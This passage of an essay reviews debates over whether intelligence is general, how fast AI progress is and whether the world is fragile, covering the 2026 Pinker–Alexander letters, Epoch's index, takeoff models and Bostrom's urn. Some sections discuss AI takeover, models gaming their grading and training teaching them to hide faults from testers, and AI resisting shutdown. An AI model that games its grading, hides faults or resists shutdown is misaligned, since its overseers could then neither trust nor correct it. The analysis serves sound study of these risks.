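To see why, suppose there are three closed boxes, each either empty or holding a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. One person opens the boxes from left to right. Another starts on the right and uses a clever rule to pick the next box. Either way, the first box opened holds a coin in four of the eight arrangements, and the first two yield at least one coin in six. If all arrangements are equally likely, the contents of one box give no clue to the others, so no rule for choosing boxes works better than any other. Wolpert had proved a similar result about learning from examples. When performance is averaged over every rule that could have produced the data,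 no method does better than guessing on cases it has not seen.

The result depends mostly on averaging over all possible problems, nearly all of which are noise. Among all strings of n zeros and ones, fewer than one in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. The rest have almost no pattern to find. The theorems therefore average mostly over worlds in which the past does not help predict the future.

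The world people live in is regular. Fire burned yesterday and will burn tomorrow, and objects fall in every country. A method that uses such regularities can do better on an enormous number of real tasks, and it does worse only in worlds where nobody lives. Legg and Hutter also assume regularity, since their weights favour environments with short descriptions. The theorems would apply to human brains too, so if they ruled out a machine with broad ability, they would also rule out people who can farm, do algebra and run a government.

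Pinker's own definition is compatible with broad ability. His phrase "use information" refers to computations that embody "logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities", and those hold on a basketball court as well as in a hospital or a bank. A mechanism that handles them well should be useful for almost any goal, though the theorems don't establish how useful. They do prove that no system can learn without assumptions, so even a brilliant one will fail in a strange enough environment. This rules out a universal problem-solver but doesn't set a limit near the human level.

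### The letters of autumn 2026

Pinker and Alexander had already been on opposite sides in 2022, and on 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and offered written arguments instead. He argued, among other things, that pessimists treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that they extend from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI, ending up with a superintelligence of "perfect omniscience".

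That objection targets one step in the argument for catastrophe, from the fact that models keep improving to the conclusion that some model will be better than people at whatever it takes to defeat them.

Alexander answered on 6 October. He did not define intelligence, since his argument needs only the everyday sense of the word, but he defended the idea that this sense refers to something real. He wrote that researchers have found a factor like g in rats, and that studies comparing species have found one in primates and something similar in birds. He suggested that the number of neurons might explain much of it. If such different brains all show a general factor, it is unlikely to be a quirk of human beings.

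The animal studies are evidence against an extreme bundle view, on which being good at one thing doesn't predict being good at anything else. But they don't show that there is a single mechanism. Pinker could say that a larger brain is like a more powerful engine, which helps a vehicle climb, tow and overtake without being the same thing as any of those abilities.

Alexander's other argument drew on Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 critics of GPT-3 had found that it could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and in 2023 he gave another example, saying that AI systems could not infer that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and later models could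 solve far harder ones.

This failure matters for the theory as well as for Pinker's reputation, because his doubt came partly from the theory. He had thought a huge training set could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world, and that better AI might need other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a system for reasoning with it. Scaling up one general method went much further than he expected. But he had also written in 2022 that success on these problems would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Someone who holds the bundle view can say that the models gained skills faster than he expected.

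Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, Pinker again called intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Four years earlier, he had written that only someone who thinks of intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best driver of a car is also a good babysitter.

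Robbins's Rand asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" The question is fair, because Alexander's October letter names many skills but does not include winning a conflict with humanity. Robbins also reports that Pinker sees an AI's need for chips and electricity made by people as a safeguard against disaster, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. A reader could accept everything Alexander says about intelligence and still agree with Pinker on that point.

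### Do AI abilities rise together?

Statistics can test part of Alexander's claim. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and puts the models and the tests on the same scale. A simple version predicts a model's result on a benchmark like this:

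expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score about 88%, and one two units below it about 12%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known results. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, because two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a third tested on both.

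The method of giving each model one number assumes a single ability, and it would produce a number even if that assumption were wrong. The number would be a poor summary if models that were strong in mathematics tended to be weak in translation. Factor analysis is a better check on the assumption because it uses the correlations among many tests to work out how much of the variation in results a single hidden score could account for.

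Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores. In people, the general factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 50%. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in the benchmarks they studied.

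The pattern is strong, but it would also appear if the bundle view were true. A company might sell a box of separate programs for translation, chess and tax returns that share no code, and spend more on all of them every year. Their scores would rise together, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though the product had no general ability. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model is a single network. But developers give each generation more computing power and better data, and these raise many scores at once. Ruan and his co-authors found that, within a family of models, the main components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Size alone explains less. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor.

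The choice of models can make the factor look stronger too. In a school for children aged five to fifteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary well because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but among the ten-year-olds it is almost useless. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 is like comparing the five-year-olds with the fifteen-year-olds, so we can learn little from it about two leading models from the same month.

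The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can come even from independent abilities. If a mind has a thousand small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 abilities that each uses. Their scores will therefore have a correlation of about 0.5. These correlations across all the tests produce a general factor, even though the mind has no general ability.

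Transfer is therefore better evidence than correlation. If training a model on one skill improves it at another it wasn't trained on, the two skills must share something. Alexander says that the better models improved at sonnets and forecasting "often without specific attempts to train these additional skills". This supports the general view more directly than any factor analysis, but it isn't conclusive. A model trained on most of the internet has been trained on plenty of sonnets and forecasts, and may have learned each skill separately.

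### Uneven ability and the search for one number

People who see the same examples have long disagreed about which ones to stress. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalled that Pinker and his allies were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Newer models make their blunders on harder tasks, but their abilities are still uneven.

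In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a large general component in AI models' benchmark scores, and a second component on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. The Claude models were good at tasks that require an AI to act on its own over many steps, but weaker at vision and mathematics than their overall level would suggest. So companies that use similar methods can still produce models with different strengths and weaknesses.

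A model can also score higher on tests yet become less useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new AI systems as they appear, judged in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "has the intelligence, but took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he continued to use mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's opinion. A defender of general ability could reply that very intelligent people can also be hard to work with.

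Measures that look simple often combine several abilities. METR's time horizon, which is based on task length, seems to capture persistence. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that the short tasks in the test tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones need specialised knowledge of machine learning and more skill at solving problems. A rising time horizon could therefore come from gains in persistence, knowledge or problem-solving. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, tracked four measures separately, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. Separate measures can show whether a gain is general or mainly in one field.

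The question became practical on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Such an agreement needs a measure of ability, and they suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

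Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the mean is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure suits the view that intelligence is one general ability, because text covers every subject. Predicting the next line of a proof, a court judgment and a love letter requires some knowledge of all three. Prediction also improves in a regular way as models grow, which is much less true of their success at particular tasks.

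Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for success. This training can make a model much better at long programming jobs without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

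Two models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in how well they act on what they know. Kaplan's objection is compatible with a general ability that perplexity measures badly. But it undermines the hope of regulating AI with a single simple number, and it gives the view that intelligence is a bundle of skills some support from inside a leading laboratory.

### From general ability to unlimited ability

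Even if intelligence is one general ability, it may have limits. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who is sceptical of superintelligence, he lists the premises Bostrom's argument needs. He separates the premise that thinking minds exist from the premise that there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level.

Aaronson argues from evolution that there is room for intelligence above the human level. The birth canal and the need to move around and find enough food limited the size of the human brain, and nothing in prehistory rewarded a talent for algebraic number theory. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped close to the best that physics allows. Alexander adds that progress in AI will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument for placing the plateau at any particular point, such as just below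 human ability.

These arguments remove one reason to expect AI to stop at the human level, but they don't establish how much a machine above that level could do. Pinker's point about observation applies to chaotic systems such as the weather, where small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings cancel the gain. No amount of intelligence can replace data that nobody has collected. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, a machine can do most of the work on a computer, and the results of 2026 suggest that progress there can be very fast. An AI with a single general ability could therefore far surpass people in one field but only slightly in another.

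An index of benchmark scores can show that one model is more able than another, but not how much more it could achieve in the world. A small gain might let an AI finish a kind of research it had always failed at, while a large gain elsewhere might make no important difference. Hanania argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, and suspects that years of arguing over g have made people too ready to imagine a linear scale that extends across species and to machines.

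Pinker mocked the idea of a superintelligence by comparing it to Superman. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but nobody thinks a large enough dose would let them fly. Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine for writing letters, playing music, managing money and simulating physics, and asks what the point would be of combining such different abilities in one device. The digital computer did combine them, because they all turned out to be forms of computation. That took about a century, though, and Pinker offered a counterexample, the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. Physics allows them, but they would be very difficult to build and barely worth having.

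An AI that was much better than people at hacking, strategy and persuasion would be enough to worry about, even if it were not omniscient and could not predict the weather a month ahead. Pinker's strongest point is therefore about the breadth of intelligence. Pessimists have to show that the abilities that let an AI write proofs and programs would also let it win a conflict with people who control its power supply and can learn from its early attacks.

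### From general ability to goals of its own

Pinker argued in 2022, alluding to the philosopher David Hume, that a system doesn't get its goals from being intelligent. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, in his view, and someone has to build it into the system from outside. He found this reassuring because engineers can choose which goals to build in.

Pessimists accept the premise that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, and they find it alarming. If it is true, a very capable system with a bad goal will pursue that goal very capably. The two sides disagree about whether developers know which goals they are building in. A developer who writes a rule into a chess program knows what the rule is, but training a language model rewards good results without specifying how the network should produce them. Alexander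 thinks a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended.

Definitions of intelligence can hide the step from general ability to motives. Legg and Hutter measured agents by the reward they collect, so anything with a high score (Υ) pursues reward by definition. Epoch's index scores language models on their answers to test questions and their success at set tasks. A model might earn its score by pursuing some aim of its own across many situations, or by doing whatever each request called for and then stopping. To conclude from the score that a model would resist shutdown, a pessimist needs a further premise about what training does to its motives, which measurements of general ability can't provide.

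## Does AI progress come smoothly or in jumps?

How much warning people get before an AI could defeat them depends on how its abilities grow. This is hard to discuss because people use "fast takeoff" for three separate claims: that progress will be discontinuous, that it will be quick, and that one project will get most of it.

### Continuity, speed and concentration

Progress is continuous if ability passes through the levels in between, and discontinuous if it skips many of them at once. Speed depends on how long the whole rise takes. Concentration is how much of the new ability one project holds.

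A jump in technology does not always give its developer a lasting lead. The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the time to send a message between Europe and America from more than a week to minutes, but a French company laid a competing cable three years later. The atomic bomb was also a jump, and the United States was the only country that had it for four years.

Progress can also be continuous and very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and to become far better than people within another year. If the rise from 20% to 100% were even, it would be a little over two percentage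 points a month, and no single month would look like a jump.

Yudkowsky expected foom to be fast and concentrated in one project, and to look like a jump to everyone outside it. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month is nearly as fast, but many owners share the gains. Evidence that progress is continuous therefore counts against part of Yudkowsky's view but does little to settle how fast progress will be.

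### The case for jumps

The best-known argument for jumps compares humans with chimpanzees. Their last common ancestor lived roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the more than 500 million years that animals have had nervous systems. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yet humans can do far more with technology, having walked on the Moon while chimpanzees use tools such as stones to crack nuts. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in its abilities, and that AI could cross a similar threshold.

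In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the argument more exact. His central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, the extra ability a mind gains by using its present ability to make minds bigger, faster or better designed. He looked for evidence about it in human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs.

Natural selection did not become a better search process as our ancestors' brains grew. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more searching than the last, growth should have slowed drastically, but it continued for millions of years. Yudkowsky concluded that the returns on searching did not fall sharply between ape and human. This assumes that the selection pressure for intelligence stayed about the same. If our ancestors increasingly competed by outwitting one another, the pressure grew,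 and brains could have kept growing despite falling returns. The evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level, while the dispute is about progress beyond it.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumptions as a curve of returns on investment and say which curves history had already ruled out. He did not claim to have measured the returns for AI.

### Why Christiano expects a gradual takeoff

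Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution is a misleading guide to whether AI progress will come in jumps. Natural selection shaped chimpanzees to survive and breed in forests, and hardly at all to invent things. A simple change could therefore make an ape much better at technology, because selection had not already favored such changes. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements early.

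This reply is strong for programming and AI research, which companies now measure and train for directly. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is aiming for, such as deceiving testers. Those could still appear as a side effect of other training, much as the ability to do algebra did in humans.

In human history, a jump in potential also did not bring an immediate jump in power. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has farmed for about 10,000. For most of that time people had modern brains and stone tools, and their power grew as they accumulated knowledge and passed it on. Someone who expects AI to progress in jumps can answer that an AI trained on human writing starts with most of that knowledge.

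Christiano argues for smooth progress on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one, and the worse version will already transform the world. Similarly, for self-improvement, a system that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is brilliant at it. When the brilliant one arrives, it will have to compete with a world that mediocre systems have already made richer and better armed.

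Christiano also proposed counting a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff could therefore be fast by historical standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called the disagreement important and admitted that he didn't really understand the other side. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

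When the two argued in late 2021, Yudkowsky objected that economic output is a poor gauge of AI progress. Laws and habits could keep AI out of housing, medicine and most other industries until very late, so the four-year doubling might never happen even if the technology had improved gradually. This is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't answer the argument about slightly worse versions, whose effects could appear in laboratories and armies before they appeared in national accounts.

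Hanson still replies that most progress comes from many small innovations. He has supported this with research finding that the gap in citations between famous and ordinary papers is about the same across disciplines. If AI depended on a few giant ideas much more than other sciences do, he would expect its citations to be more concentrated. Citations are a rough measure, since they reflect how many researchers used an idea, not how much it improved AI systems.

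### How often technology has jumped

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps, or discontinuities, and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate had happened at once. If the record for the longest bridge had been growing by five metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 500 metres, that would be a discontinuity of 100 years. The group classed discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large.

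AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends and lists 88 discontinuities, which are sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can cause several. In many cases, the earlier trend was too unclear for the discontinuity to mean much. Only ten events produced a large discontinuity that clearly departed from the past trend, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph, the steamship *Great Eastern* and an Egyptian pyramid.

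These counts probably overstate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the investigators chose cases in which they already suspected a jump. Grace (2020) also warned in *Discontinuous progress in history* that much of the data was unreliable and that the method involved many judgments. Even in this sample, 18 of the 38 trends had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

The ten clear cases had different causes. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy that released thousands of times more per kilogram than ordinary explosives. The *Great Eastern* used familiar methods, but its builders paid for a ship several times larger than any before it. AI could in principle jump by either route. A jump from higher spending is less likely where many rich companies already spend about as much as they can on the next model, because the easy increases in size have already been made.

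### When AI does the research

A simple model shows what happens to the pace when AI takes over AI research. Let A be the level of AI software and R the total amount of research done so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

The exponent r is the return on research. If r is 2, doubling the total research R makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, the same doubling makes it only about 1.4 times as good. If the AI does the research, R grows at a rate equal to A, the quality of the software.

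Doubling A requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the software doing the research works twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

| Return on research, r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
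|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Whether that takes three years or a thousand depends only on r, and the dividing line is r = 1, as k = 1 was in Fermi's reactor. None of these curves contains a jump, because even at r = 2 the software passes through every intermediate level. Someone can therefore accept what Christiano wrote about slightly worse versions and still expect a very fast takeoff.

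If r stayed above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which is impossible. So r must fall as programs approach the best that the hardware allows. It may also differ between weak and strong systems.

Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it in 2024 at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition software. Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central estimate of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. That range for r is too wide for the model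 to support either side much more than the other. Small differences in r, which nobody has measured well, could determine whether progress fizzles out or accelerates explosively.

### Chips and experiments as a bottleneck

The model leaves out computing power. AI researchers learn by training models and seeing what happens, and a million automated researchers who share the same chips can't run a million times as many experiments. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking will only double its speed.

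Suppose that doubling the software level makes research only 1.4 times faster, because experiments hold it back. At r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.78 / 1.4, or about 1.27, times as long. The takeoff therefore slows down, although it accelerated at the same r before the model included this limit.

The estimates of r may also be too high for this reason. Researchers gained chips as well as colleagues over the period covered, so a calculation that attributes all the progress to people will overstate what extra thinking can do alone. Defenders of a fast takeoff answer that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that cleverer researchers pick more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with about a decade of data from leading AI companies.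 They found that researchers could largely replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but could hardly replace it in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The historical record therefore does not yet settle how much a shortage of computing power would slow progress.

Reports from inside AI companies are more recent but harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd discusses what Anthropic's researchers said about their productivity. In February 2026 the median researcher said that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. For the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, the average answer was a fourfold increase. One of 18 researchers thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level colleague, while nobody had thought that of Opus.

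Todd doubts the size of these gains, because people judge them badly. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. He also thinks the researchers' higher productivity was probably not enough to explain how good Mythos was. But METR later found that AI itself probably caused most of the recent acceleration. In any case, writing code four times as fast doesn't let a researcher make discoveries at that rate if the code then has to wait for chips to run on.

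### The trend in 2025 and 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the longest consistent series of measurements of AI ability. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record for ordinary language models rose by 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024, and since then the record has risen by 14 points a year.

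A company that releases models more often can appear to improve faster. To guard against this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including one that spread each gain evenly over the days between releases. It reached the same broad conclusions each time.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch's trend line, calculated from models released up to June, gave 168 for that week. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, but the score was still just inside the forecast's 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Changes in the index may account for some of the difference. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch later reported the same model at 169. If Fable's score includes a similar shift, the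 model was only two or three months ahead of the trend. One such result is weak evidence of a new acceleration.

People who expect smooth progress can point to how steady the gains have been. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and none beat the previous record by more than about six points. By the standard AI Impacts applied to historical cases, even a moderate discontinuity would be ten years of progress at once. That is 140 points at the current rate, while GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 are less than 50 points apart.

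They can also point to how quickly rivals caught up. OpenAI's o1-mini began the reasoning era with a score of 137, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 140. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, scored between OpenAI's best models of February and March. Fable 5.2 held the record alone for about a week before Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. These results are evidence against a single project being far ahead, at least among released models. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, and a public index can't measure those leads.

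People who expect jumps can fairly reply that a change of method more than doubled the rate of progress. When o1-mini came out, it beat the previous record by about a year's progress at the old rate. That is far from foom, but it is the kind of jump we should expect if insights about architecture matter. They can add that people still guided most of the research behind these results, so the trend describes the period before AI drives its own improvement, much like the early layers of Fermi's pile, before the chain reaction could sustain itself.

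Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the measure. The index has risen in a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown roughly tenfold a year over the same period. A steady gain in reliability can also bring a sudden gain in usefulness. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 99% it will finish in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. An employer who tried each version would see the system go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a few releases.

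A threshold of this kind may still lie ahead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The world economy also hasn't begun anything like a four-year doubling, so by Christiano's test the takeoff hasn't started. The trends of 2025 and 2026 are therefore indirect evidence about what it will be like.

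### Smooth progress can still be dangerous

Gradual progress has advantages for safety. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it. During a slow takeoff, researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and governments can respond to problems they have seen. The paper's writers found this case stronger than they had expected.

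Smooth progress gives governments time to respond only if it is also slow. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, and a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law, that length will have grown 64-fold by the time the law takes effect. Even if the growth is smooth, the law will have been written for much weaker systems. Competition makes this worse, because each company sees rivals close behind and has a reason not to wait.

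Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, and he is also among the more worried people in the field. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that models in training are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. That fault can grow a little with each generation, without any jump in progress, while the models become more useful and companies can give them more control.

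His forecast is compatible with what he wrote in 2018. A slightly worse version of a dangerous system should come first and serve as a warning, but it will also be a valuable product, so people may fix the fault they can see and carry on. If training then teaches the next model to hide the fault, a smooth record of improvement could falsely reassure them.

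## How easily could advanced AI cause a catastrophe?

Early warnings help only if the first serious failure leaves people able to respond. Some people think AI could do a lot of damage before civilization was in real danger. Others think a capable enough system could cause a catastrophe the first time it had the opportunity.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known statement of the fragile-world view. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people haven't been especially careful about what they draw.

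In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal. If ten million people could each destroy a city, and only one in a million of them did, ten cities would be destroyed.

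Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop people from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

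He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have something to gain from mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to hit back |
| 2b | Very many people gain from doing a little harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
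| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its makers overlook | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Careful people do overlook things. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It reached 15 megatons because both kinds of lithium in the bomb contributed, and they had assumed that only one would. In 1942, scientists in the American bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky that the error was in the 1954 calculation and not the earlier one.

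AI could fit several rows of the table. It could give expert help to people with terrible motives, reward states for racing ahead without precautions, or have goals its makers failed to notice. It could also speed up research in general, so that people draw from the urn much faster.

### Fragility without a black ball

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, adds that harmless technologies can accumulate until so many things depend on one another that one shock makes them fail together, even without a single terrible invention. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm needs satellites, imported chips, ordering software and remote servers, and if the servers fail, many farms lose them on the same day.

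Suppose a system needs all N of its parts, and each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has a 63% chance of failing. Giving every part an independent backup lowers that to about 1%, because a part and its backup both fail only once in 10,000 times.

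But backups are often less independent than they look. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against parts shortages, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from the same factory. Manheim expects firms to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a firm can lose no more than what it owns, while its collapse may hurt many others.

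He also names developments that would prove him wrong. New technologies might be sturdier as well as more efficient, society might become rich enough to afford plenty of spares, or engineers might learn to find weak points before they fail. AI could plausibly help engineers find those weak points, but the same ability would also help an attacker choose where to strike.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

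Pessimists add that a system much smarter than its opponents would find weaknesses they had missed. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages AI could have over people, including speed and mathematical ability, and treats each as enough by itself for AI to outperform them quickly. On this view, blocking every route people can imagine would offer limited protection.

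A common illustration is that a chess beginner cannot say how a grandmaster will win, but can be sure of losing. This is a fair answer to anyone who refuses to worry about AI until somebody produces a detailed plan of attack. But a grandmaster who started with only a king and two pawns would probably lose to a beginner with a full set of pieces, because skill can make up for a lack of resources only to some extent. An AI planning a conflict with humanity would start with few resources of its own. Unlike a chess player, it would also have to learn some of the rules by trial and error, possibly in view of the people it was trying to defeat.

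### Why the world may be hard to break

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects arguments that the world is robust from forecasters who took part under pseudonyms in a 2023 study. Several sceptics stressed how widely people are scattered. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Another pointed out that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live by subsistence in the countryside, so more than seven million people would remain even if everyone else died.

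Gus, a sceptic, suspected that thinking of a way to kill everyone might be easier than carrying it out before anyone could respond. Ash, another sceptic, doubted that AI could kill everyone without great advances in robotics, and pointed out how hard it is to keep machines running. James compared humanity to an immune system. He said that people react when an AI does something harmful, and that they will have other AIs to help them hunt for the dangerous ones, so he would not necessarily raise his forecast after a bad incident.

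Some concerned participants acknowledged that these points had merit. Stella wrote that even a superintelligence might fail to break into military computers if many other AIs were nearly as capable and wanted to keep it out. She noted that most extinction scenarios require an AI much smarter than all its rivals, including other AIs. This defence depends on smooth progress and on enough of the other AIs being on humanity's side.

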